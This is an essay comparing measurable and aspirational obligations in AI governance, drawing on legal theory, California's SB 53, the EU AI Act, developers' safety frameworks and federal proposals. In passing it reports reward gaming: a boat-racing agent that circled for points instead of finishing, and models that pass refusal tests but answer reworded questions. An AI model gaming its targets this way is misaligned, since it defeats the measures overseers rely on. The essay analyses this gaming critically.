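# Measurable and Aspirational Obligations in AI Governance, and How Targets Get Gamed

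## What makes an obligation measurable or aspirational

In AI governance, an obligation is a duty that a law, a contract or a company's own policy places on the people who build or use AI systems. An obligation is measurable if an outsider could check whether it has been met using a stated number, date, test or observable act. It is aspirational if it states a goal or a value, such as safety or fairness, so that deciding whether it has been met takes judgement. Lawmakers and companies use both kinds, often in one document, and people have long disagreed about which does more good.

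Most of the obligations come from statutes and from developers' published safety frameworks. The statutes include the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its own models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more later made the same promise. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

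### One aim in four wordings

Suppose the aim is to keep an AI model from helping anyone make a biological or chemical weapon. The simplest approach is to state as a value that AI should never help build weapons of mass destruction. Almost everyone would agree with that, but it specifies almost nothing about what a developer has to do. A legislature could turn the value into a broad, binding duty by requiring developers to take "appropriate measures" against such help and fining those who don't. A regulator or court would then usually decide, after the fact, whether a developer's measures were appropriate.

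California chose a process obligation, a duty to plan, test, document or report without a prescribed result. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in its entry *California SB 53* (2025). A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing, among other things, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer decides how much capability is too much. The first catastrophic risk the statute lists is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

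The aim can also become a test with a pass mark. xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok chatbot, set one in its December 2025 safety framework. It had built a set of harmless and restricted questions on biology and chemistry with the biosecurity group SecureBio, and its criterion for releasing a model was that the model answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions. Anyone with the questions could check that figure, but the set is internal, so an outsider would need xAI's help. In the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, the section on accepting risk contains no figure, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

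### Rules, proxies and bad fit

Legal theorists have long discussed this choice, usually with examples from traffic. A rule is a norm whose content the rule-maker fixes before anyone acts, such as a speed limit. A broad principle is a norm whose content officials settle case by case, such as "drive safely". Lawyers call a broad principle a "standard", as Korobkin (2000) does in contrasting it with a limit of 65 miles per hour. That term can confuse readers here because an engineer's technical standard is nearly the opposite, a detailed specification that a standards body issues.

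In the standard account of why rules misfire, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that rules are generalisations, and generalisations have exceptions. A rule is over-inclusive where it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive where it misses conduct that its purpose gives reason to cover. A minimum driving age of sixteen is both, since it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Schauer's best-known illustration, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies to AI law, compares "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". The speed limit also errs in both directions, because some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe and some driving below it is dangerous. "Drive safely" avoids these errors because it simply restates the purpose, but it gives the driver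 and the police officer no measurement they can both check. An officer enforcing the speed limit decides only how fast the car was going, whereas an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what counts as an offence.

Schauer argues that a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even where it fits badly. If they dropped it whenever following it would work against its purpose, it would be a rule of thumb. One of his examples is *United States v. Locke* (1985), which concerned a statute that required certain filings "before December 31". The claimants filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court enforced the deadline as written, although the wording was obviously a drafting mistake. A deadline that people cannot argue their way around will produce some cases like this one.

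Officials do sometimes correct rules, though narrowing a rule seems to come more easily than widening it. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign narrows its rule when it admits a guide dog and widens it when it turns away a bear. Schauer thought that narrowing appears to involve less assertion of authority, but warned that the appearance may mislead. xAI's 2025 framework allowed for narrowing. Its restricted topics included growing viruses in cell cultures or eggs, which is ordinary work for vaccine researchers, and the company reserved the right to open restricted answers to vetted users. Widening would be needed to cover a dangerous question that nobody thought to put in the test set, since a model can answer it every time and still get a perfect score.

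In these examples, speed is a proxy, meaning a quantity that someone measures in place of what the rule-maker cares about. A target is a level of a proxy to which someone has attached a reward or a penalty, so 55 miles per hour and one answer in twenty are both targets. Targets encourage gaming, which means improving the measured result without a matching improvement in what it stands for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a 2016 case in which researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to build into the training. The program drove in circles, hitting other boats and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished the course. Goodhart's law is the usual name for the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

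A metric can also be poor from the start and mislead even if nobody games it. One cause is selection for convenience, which means choosing a metric because it is easy to collect or meet rather than because it tracks the aim.

### Precise is not the same as binding

Whether an obligation is measurable is separate from whether it is enforceable, though people often confuse the two. A duty is binding if a legal or contractual penalty backs it, however vague its wording. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) found that in international agreements, legal obligation and precision "can vary independently". The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but expressly not binding. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was legally binding, but it committed its parties mostly to generalities.

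AI governance has all four combinations. California's Senate Bill 53 sets two reporting deadlines, both backed by civil penalties. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has specific goals that carry no such penalty. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a public list of what the company intends to achieve over the coming months and years. The list is part of a policy that Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that the company publishes the list because it hopes public goals will act as a "forcing function" on its own departments.

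Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding but vague. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives no number. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so an outsider can check that a figure is there but cannot tell from the Act whether it is good enough. The duty begins to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) call for systems that are robust, secure and safe. They are a recommendation, and Abbott and colleagues note that states normally intend recommendations to create no legal duty.

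| | Binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | California's fifteen-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | Anthropic's public list of specific safety goals |
| Vague | The EU AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" | The OECD AI Principles |

A voluntary commitment can become legally binding without a change of wording. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a number that a company chose for itself may acquire legal force. xAI presented its 2025 framework, including its pass mark, as compliant with that law.

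The table also does not show how strict an obligation is. A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one, as Abbott and colleagues show with an example from Schauer. Drivers who normally do 50, and who take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed, will slow to 40 at a sign reading "drive slowly" but will not slow down for a limit of 55. xAI's 2025 framework contained a precise but lenient limit. Alongside the weapons criterion, it required a dishonesty rate below 50%, so a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed. The rate was measured on MASK, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, for comparing AI systems) that checks whether a model will lie under pressure.

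The effect of a vague duty depends a good deal on who interprets it. American antitrust law rests on a very general ban on restraints of trade, and it works because courts have spent more than a century defining what the ban covers. Agreements between states often have no such court. Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors whom imprecise norms are supposed to govern then interpret those norms themselves, and can be expected to do so in their own favor. A company that judges for itself whether its remaining risk is "acceptable" is in much the same position.

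### What there is to measure

Rule-makers who want a checkable obligation can measure what goes into a model, what the developer does, how the model performs in tests, or what happens in the world. Senate Bill 53 uses all four. The measures that are easy to check early tend to be the least closely connected to the harms people worry about.

Inputs can be measured earliest. The Californian law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Both figures are thresholds, measured levels at which legal duties or company safeguards begin to apply. A developer can work out which side of them it will fall on before training starts. Neither figure measures what the finished model can do. The legislature evidently expected the figures to become outdated, since it required a state agency to recommend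 each year whether to update the definitions. The agency must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

Whether a developer has followed a process is easy to check because processes leave documents behind. Anyone can look online to see whether a developer has published a framework, and whether a notice of a material change included a justification. These checks don't show whether the plan is any good, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The same problem arises when people try to make a vague duty checkable. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the EU's accuracy requirement into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. A very inaccurate system would pass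 that question if its documentation reported the inaccuracy.

Test results give more information about the model itself. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and evaluation-based regulation makes duties or permissions depend on such tests. A score is easy to compare with a pass mark, but it holds only for the test that produced it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model wrongly complied with harmful requests at a rate of 0.00 in ordinary chat. On AgentHarm, which tests models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools, the rate was 0.30. If a regulator set the limit at 0.05, the model would pass the chat test but exceed the limit sixfold on AgentHarm, so the choice of test can largely determine the result.

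Outcomes are what people care about, but they are the hardest measure to use. The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. (The earlier draft set the human toll at more than 100 deaths.) Disasters on that scale will, one hopes, be too rare to count, and once one happens, the rule has already failed. A year without one could reflect either a safe model or luck.

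Reporting smaller incidents helps, but how much it helps depends largely on how an incident is defined. In California, theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fifteen-day reporting period therefore does not start if thieves have copied the weights but not yet used them. It also does not start if the developer has failed to discover an incident.

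### Three positions

Those who favour measurable obligations accept that these will sometimes fit badly, because outsiders can check whether they have been met. Defenders of broad principles reply that AI changes too quickly for any fixed number, and prefer to let regulators and courts judge each case. A third approach is to have companies write their own detailed rules and then hold them to those rules. California has partly taken this approach.

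Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether companies and governments keep specific commitments more often than vague ones, why measures fail once they become targets, and whether tests of AI systems are good enough to base legal obligations on. It also matters who gets to choose the metrics.

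## The case for measurable obligations

AI companies have made many safety promises, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the companies have kept them. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the US Senate with allies including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media. They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies follow "even their own commitments to security and safety". People who share this complaint tend to want duties that outsiders can check, and they make five claims for them.

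A company with a checkable duty knows before it acts what it has to do. If it must report incidents "promptly", it has to guess what a court will later consider prompt, whereas California's fifteen-day deadline avoids that guesswork. Developers also benefit from specified criteria, because they cannot test a model against criteria they have not been told. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases of frontier models, the most advanced ones, on "unspecified criteria".

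Outsiders can also detect a breach of a measurable obligation. A prosecutor needs two dates to show that a developer missed a deadline, but needs an expert to show that it was not prompt, and the developer will hire another expert in response. Most of the case for measurable obligations depends on this claim, which holds only if somebody outside the company can obtain the two dates. ARI and its allies asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits as well as binding requirements.

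Measurement lets a regulator or customer rank companies that report the same quantity, measured in the same way. Ranking is impossible when the companies only describe their testing as rigorous.

Vague duties are also easy to reinterpret under pressure. Suppose a company has promised "adequate" safeguards, its new model is ready, and a competitor has just released one. The people who judge adequacy now have a strong motive to find the safeguards adequate, and may sincerely believe that they are. Whether a measure counts as reasonable also usually depends on its cost, which the company knows much better than the regulator does and has reason to overstate. A company can still change a numerical commitment, but the change is easier to see, as xAI's two frameworks show. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of having "walked back or worked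 around its own safety commitments" within two years.

The last argument for measurable obligations is that they make a developer's promises more credible. Mittelstadt (2019) observed in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without clear and enforceable obligations, and can still improve its reputation. A specific promise is riskier for a company that does not mean to keep it, so making one is some evidence of good faith. This matters most when a company would slow down only if its competitors did, because it can rely on a competitor's promise only if it would find out about a breach.

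Even if all these claims are true, a checkable duty can still aim at the wrong thing. How often companies keep specific promises, and how often they game them, are separate questions of fact.

### When a rule is worth its cost

Writing a checkable duty takes a lot of work, because someone has to determine the right number in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed when this work is worthwhile. With a rule, lawmakers do the work themselves. With a standard, meaning a broad principle, they leave it until later. Each company then has to predict what a court would decide, and the court has to decide if there is a dispute. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to follow and enforce. Lawmakers write the law once, but companies and officials apply it repeatedly, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often the same situation recurs.

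If a law costs W to write and a to apply in each case, its total cost over n cases is W + n × a. A rule that costs more to write than a broad principle but less to apply becomes cheaper once n exceeds the difference in writing costs divided by the difference in costs per case. In an invented example, a rule on testing AI models costs $3 million to write and $20,000 per case to apply, while a broad principle costs $600,000 to write and $100,000 per case to apply. The break-even point is $2.4 million divided by $80,000, or 30 cases.

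| Cases before the law needs replacing | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the broad principle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3.4 million | $2.6 million |
| 30 | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| 40 | $3.8 million | $4.6 million |
| 10,000 | $203 million | $1,000.6 million |

Traffic law belongs in the bottom row, while frontier AI seems to belong near the top. If five developers each release four major models a year, a rule that is out of date after twelve months will have covered only 20 cases, too few to justify the work of writing it. On these figures, the small number of firms and the speed of change both favour the broad principle.

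That conclusion depends on the figures, though. A dispute over whether a frontier developer took appropriate measures could easily cost far more than $100,000. At $1 million per case, the rule is cheaper from the third case onwards. Updating a rule should also cost less than writing it from scratch. If each annual revision costs $500,000 and the other figures keep their original values, the rule has cost $4.3 million by the end of the second year and the principle $4.6 million. The number of cases also depends on the duty. Model releases are rare, but incident reports, security checks and routine filings are frequent, even with five firms. Kaplow's analysis therefore supports rules for reporting and record-keeping fairly clearly, but is much less decisive about limits on model capabilities.

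The calculation so far covers only the cost of running the law, not its effect on behaviour. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because they can find out cheaply what it requires. This probably matters more than running costs where the harm could be catastrophic. If a court gives "appropriate measures" a precise meaning after a disaster, the precedent will help later developers but will come too late to prevent that disaster.

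Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, which bears on Schauer's worry about bad fit. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour fits badly largely because it is simple. Lawmakers could set different limits for rain, darkness and heavy traffic, and the law would still be a rule. The extra detail would improve the fit but make the rule harder to write and learn.

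### The complaint against AI ethics principles

Much of the recent enthusiasm for measurable duties comes from disappointment with aspirational ones. By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped such documents and found convergence on five ideas (transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy) but substantial disagreement about what these meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

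Mittelstadt thought the agreement hid more disagreement than it resolved. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several reasonable meanings that lead to different requirements, and the differences emerge only when someone has to build something. The principles resembled those of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt found that AI development lacked the supports medicine has. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a formal duty to do so. They also have a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into everyday practice. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas most software engineers don't need one.

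Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, went further and called the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Companies can define a word like "justice" to suit products they have already decided to build. Munn notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. The outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles had no power to veto a project. Munn also cites interviews at five companies involved in AI development, where everyone interviewed thought ethics was important but said their development work took no account of it.

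This evidence supports the complaint about vague codes better than it supports replacing them with measurable ones. Both Mittelstadt and Munn cite an experiment in which researchers told software developers and students to consider their profession's code of ethics. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. The experiment did not include a more measurable code, so we cannot conclude from it that one would have worked better. Mittelstadt also reports a meta-analysis in which codes affected unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This finding supports enforcement, but vague duties can be enforced too.

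Both critics also see limits to measurement. Munn praises work that breaks ethics down into "measurable metrics and discrete goals", such as rebalancing the data behind a facial analysis system that misclassifies darker-skinned people, but scorns the idea that mathematics has resolved fairness. Mittelstadt recommends independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, but warns against simplifying ethical debates until a computer can handle them, and notes that people often treat codes as checklists.

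Defenders of principles reply that critics expect principles to achieve what should be left to later steps. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, until something more formal exists, a company's declared principles can serve as a "North Star" for internal audits of its systems before release. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) offers a method for the defence sector in which an independent board, with members from different interest groups, interprets the principles and derives specific criteria from them.

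Another reply is that some vagueness is unavoidable. Suppose an AI system predicts who will repay a loan, and repayment rates differ between two groups. Unless its predictions are perfect, the system generally cannot give scores that mean the same thing in both groups and make errors at the same rate in both. Both properties are sensible definitions of fairness, and the better choice may depend on the setting. A guideline can state fairness as a general value and require developers to choose a definition, publish it and keep to it.

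These replies are reasonable, but they concede much of the argument. In each of them, somebody eventually turns the principle into a condition that a reviewer can check. The remaining dispute is about who does this and whether anyone requires them to.

### What current proposals would make checkable

ARI's blueprint would have the government require some AI developers to publish a safety framework. The requirement would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The framework would cover five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, harmful manipulation, and AI that escapes human control. For each danger, the developer would have to state its tests, why they are good enough, which results trigger a response, and when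 it will notify the authorities.

California already requires something similar. The main addition is binding federal minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain. A regulator would set these and update them periodically, using developers' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and examiners' findings. Developers would contribute expertise, but ARI insists that "input is different from authorship". The regulator could relax technical details as safety methods improve, but new requirements could not lower the margin of safety, and someone would still have to judge whether they did.

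Government examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. ARI regards the first check as a technical matter of comparing conduct with a published text, and would eventually let accredited private firms help with it, but it would never delegate the second.

The most specific metrics concern the automation of AI research. Every quarter, developers would confidentially report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of several categories, and the share of autonomous outputs that a human has examined. They would report any material change within four business days. ARI prefers these figures because an auditor can check them. Developers could supplement but not replace them with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a human researcher's time the AI's work is worth. The statute would fix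 the broad categories and leave the details of measurement to the regulator, which, in Kaplow's framework, makes the rule easier to revise.

Proposals in Congress are less detailed or rely more on judgement. A 269-page bipartisan bill released in June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In October Senator Maria Cantwell called for mandatory safety requirements and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Other negotiators preferred a broad duty. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes an approach that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable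 steps to prevent harm.

### Whether precision is possible only for trivial matters

ARI's blueprint sets firm numbers for who is covered and when filings are due. The central question is how safe a model must be, and there the blueprint uses the word "adequate" and leaves the regulator to define it. It sets no pass mark for any of the five dangers. This might seem to confirm an old suspicion that lawmakers can be precise only about things that matter little.

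Drink-driving law is a good counterexample. Few things matter more on a road than whether a driver is impaired, and "impaired" is about as vague as "adequate". Yet most American states can set a limit of 0.08% alcohol in the blood because researchers have measured how the risk of a crash rises with alcohol. Lawmakers can be precise when they know how the number relates to the harm, and they can know this about grave matters as well as trivial ones. Such knowledge is still limited for AI. Nobody has comparable data relating a model's score on a biology test to the chance of an attack, so the objection has real force against capability limits today.

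Lawmakers can also specify precisely what happens while a vague question remains open. Under the blueprint, a developer should halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. A government emergency order to stop a model would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Either provision could determine whether a very valuable model stays on the market, even though neither defines safety.

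A regulator can learn something important about human control of a company's research from a simple statistic, without first settling what good oversight is. For example, a developer might report that people examined 2% of the work its AI researchers produced, down from 30% a year earlier. The developer could raise the figure again by having staff approve outputs without reading them, so the blueprint pairs it with a judgement about whether the volume and speed of the work still allow a supervisor to assess it properly.

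## The case for broad principles

Defenders of broad principles start from the missing pass mark in ARI's blueprint. They argue that a legislature that set one today would be guessing, and that developers would then organise their safety work around the guess. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version of this argument for frontier AI. It recommends that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, have regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and add rules as people learn what works.

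### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues accept much of the case for rules, which give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce. But they worry that it is hard to draft a good rule without knowing which conduct would reduce the risk. Drafting a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" doesn't require that knowledge. The principle leaves the choice of methods to developers, who are likely to know more about them than officials do. It also gives developers a reason to look for better methods, since they would gain no legal benefit from inventing a new one if the law prescribed another.

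Broad principles have drawbacks too. A cautious company may do more than it needs to and a reckless one less than it should, because each interprets the duty according to its own tolerance for risk. Regulators with wide discretion may treat companies inconsistently. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a safeguard fails, because the company can say it followed a reasonable interpretation of the law and the regulator can respond that the company chose that interpretation itself.

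Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each requirement can usefully be, rather than choosing between rules and principles for a whole law. The answer depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what reduces it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. Schuett and colleagues then ask who should supply the detail: the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes technical standards.

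For evaluations, the loosest requirement they consider would oblige developers to use adequate methods for testing their systems. A tighter one would name the types of capability to test, involve independent third parties and require developers to take the results into account when deciding on release. The tightest would prescribe the whole testing regime. For now, they favour requirements near the loose end, even in technical standards, largely because of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Prompts, software tools and extra training can all raise a model's score a good deal, but the best combination differs between models, and a developer's own staff are best placed to find it.

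Suppose a law requires developers to put 500 biology questions to each model in ordinary chat, and forbids release if the model answers more than 20% correctly. One model answers 15% correctly and passes, but would have answered 45% correctly with a search tool and better prompts. The developer has obeyed the law without learning what a determined user could do with the model. If the law instead required adequate testing methods, a regulator could object that the developer had tested the model without tools, provided the regulator knew enough to ask about them.

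They reach the opposite conclusion about reporting. Governments know roughly what information they need about a model, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it, so reporting requirements can already be quite specific. Kaplow's analysis of costs supports the same conclusion.

### What the proposal assumes

The proposal rests on seven assumptions. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are immature. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, yet they can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich.

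Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if any of these assumptions is contested. It could list permitted training procedures, ban particular capabilities or cap the computing power used in training. Some of the assumptions matter more than others. If safety practices mature faster than expected, lawmakers can add rules sooner, as planned in the proposal. If university researchers can improve safety methods as well as developers can, the argument about innovation is weaker, but the other arguments still hold. But the proposal fails if regulators cannot judge what companies do, because developers would then decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

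The assumption about incentives also supports both sides. A company that wants to spend less on safety will interpret a principle in its own favor, but it will also look for loopholes in a rule. Schuett and colleagues admit that they don't know which problem is worse. They propose oversight by regulators, who would have investigative powers and might require developers to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying it. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent evaluators would test the models, and auditors would check that companies had followed their own safety policies.

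A principle can take effect on the day a law does, but regulators may need years to recruit people who can find the flaws in a safety case. Schuett and colleagues call for regulators to build that capacity urgently. Until regulators have it, the public gets the company's interpretation of the principle with little check on it.

British financial regulation provides a warning about broad principles. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, examined the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, which had recently moved towards principles. In 2007 politicians and firms on both sides of the Atlantic admired the approach, but a year later the credit crisis and the failure of the bank Northern Rock had made it look lax to many. The crisis doesn't settle whether principles work, because the parliamentary criticism that Black cites concerned the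 regulator's risk-based supervision, a related but separate policy, and because the regulator had also kept several thousand pages of detailed rules.

Black's account of the conditions such a regime needs transfers better to AI. Firms must want to do more than the minimum, enforcement must be predictable, and regulator and firms must already trust each other considerably. Without political support for tough enforcement, regulators may interpret their own powers cautiously. Schuett and colleagues assume that competition pushes developers to underinvest in safety, which gives regulators little reason to trust them. They would rely on inspectors instead, and whether inspectors can substitute for trust is an open question. Black adds that detailed rules would not necessarily avoid these difficulties.

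American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction from the one Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI. They describe how regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, once it was clear that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. Regulators could start with rules because the US military had developed the technology, so the government initially knew more than industry did, whereas AI companies know more about their technology than the government does.

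### When principles are more certain than rules

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite disputes even the point granted so far, that rules are more predictable than principles. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), he argues that rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and the stakes are modest, but that principles give more when the conduct is complex and changing and large economic interests are involved. He had earlier questioned the reliability of detailed rules in research on nursing-home inspections.

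The reasoning is easiest to follow in tax law. A legislature writes a rule, and an adviser designs a transaction that satisfies its words but defeats its purpose. The legislature adds a second rule to close the gap, which creates new boundaries for the adviser to work around. After many rounds, each rule may be clear by itself, but nobody can say with confidence what the law as a whole requires. Decker (2018), in *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a review for the UK government, quotes Braithwaite's remark that the accumulated rules become "sign posts" for people trying to avoid them.

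*Making tax law more certain* (Braithwaite, 2003) proposes that the legislature make a set of overarching principles binding, including one against tax avoidance. The legislature would then write perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common transactions and explain that each is an example of how the principles apply. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would take precedence. By Schauer's definition these would hardly be rules, since judges would abandon them whenever they fitted a case badly.

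An AI law could borrow this design. Suppose its binding principle requires developers to keep the risk of weapons assistance low, and an illustrative rule says that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions. A developer trains its model to refuse those questions, but the model still answers them when a user rewords them slightly. The developer would have complied with an ordinary rule, but under Braithwaite's scheme it has still broken the law because it has not kept the risk low.

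The scheme is demanding for judges, who may keep giving priority to the rules out of habit, a problem Braithwaite discusses. Duff, in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, agrees that combining detailed rules with principles can make tax law more certain, but notes that general anti-avoidance rules are notoriously difficult to apply. They are hardest to apply in common-law countries whose tax statutes already consist of detailed rules. Braithwaite and Duff both look to continuing discussion among judges, practitioners and others to build a shared understanding of what the principles require.

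AI fits the first half of this theory better than the second. Frontier development is complex and changes quickly, and a great deal of money depends on it, but a shared understanding of good conduct is harder to find. The law firm Gowling WLG said in 2026 that principles work for solicitors largely because most can already tell acceptable from questionable conduct. It doubted that AI has the same common culture, though it thought principles might still be the "least worst option".

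High stakes also mean something different in the two fields. If a court decides three years late that a tax scheme was unlawful, the government can still collect the money, but a late ruling on biological safeguards cannot undo an attack. The theory explains well why people get around detailed rules when doing so is profitable, but it is less useful for dangers that regulators have to prevent the first time.

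### Tests that expire

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, think that even a good measure will deteriorate once developers compete on it. This is another reason to distrust fixed numbers, besides Schuett and colleagues' worry that regulators don't yet know the right measure.

AI benchmarks change the models they measure because developers choose training methods that raise the score. Sometimes the test questions also get into the training data, as OpenAI disclosed had happened by accident with several benchmarks and its GPT-4 model. A higher score may then mean that a model is more capable, or only that it has seen the questions. Gasser and colleagues argue that replacing each benchmark that is no longer useful with a harder one delays the problem without addressing its cause.

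Proponents of broad principles want oversight bodies to examine their own instruments as regularly as they examine AI systems. They cite the Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990 with a mirror whose shape was wrong by about two microns. The contractor had tested the mirror, but with badly calibrated equipment and no effective independent cross-check. An AI regulator would look for similar faults in its benchmarks. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and scores that rise with no matching improvement in real use.

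They also want several measures instead of one overall score. For an automated hiring system, the measures might be how accurately it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its performance holds up for applicants from other backgrounds or periods. An average could hide a sharp fall in one measure if another rose. Finally, they want every major evaluation framework to include a sunset clause, under which a benchmark lapses unless reviewers confirm that it still measures what it was meant to.

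Gasser and colleagues do seem to reject measurement in one passage. They imagine a platform that promotes divisive content because its AI is rewarded for user engagement. In place of the engagement target, they suggest a regular review in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. This proposal is close to a broad principle with a procedure attached.

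The rest of their proposal addresses single, fixed targets, and they call measurement unstable rather than useless. A sunset clause is itself a measurable obligation, since anyone can check whether a benchmark has expired. A regulator can also require several measures without relying on judgement. For example, a law could set a pass mark for each of the three hiring measures and ban any system that missed one. The regulator needs judgement only when it lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. So the essay supports rules that lawmakers revise on a timetable at least as well as it supports principles.

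The claim that all metrics decay under enough pressure is probably too strong as a guide to law. Blood alcohol limits have lasted for decades because drivers have few ways to lower the reading other than drinking less. Expiry dates for benchmarks make most sense where a developer can improve the score without improving the model. But if a benchmark lapses before anyone has agreed on a successor, there is no limit in force.

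To tell whether a benchmark still works, reviewers would need information about how models behave after release, and there isn't much of it. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped compared with testing before release.

### Britain's principles without a statute

The UK has gone furthest in relying on principles alone. Its 2023 white paper on AI set out five: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it corrected. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and financial services, to apply the principles in their own fields, rather than creating a new regulator for AI. The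 white paper raised the possibility of later requiring regulators to have regard to the principles, but as of late 2026 the principles are still non-statutory.

Broad principles work best where other law already applies. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, regulators and courts can enforce data protection, equality and financial rules, and the principles can help regulators interpret those rules consistently. A medical regulator can also ask different questions about a diagnostic tool than a financial regulator asks about the loan system, which would be harder under a single set of AI rules.

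Britain has much less existing regulation to build on for developers of frontier models. No regulator has general responsibility for deciding whether a new model is safe to release. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test models, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot forbid a release. Schuett and colleagues wanted principles that developers had to follow and regulators able to correct them. Britain has adopted principles without meeting either condition, so its experience is weak evidence of whether their full proposal would work. It does show how easily a government can adopt principles while postponing the harder steps of making them binding and equipping regulators to correct developers.

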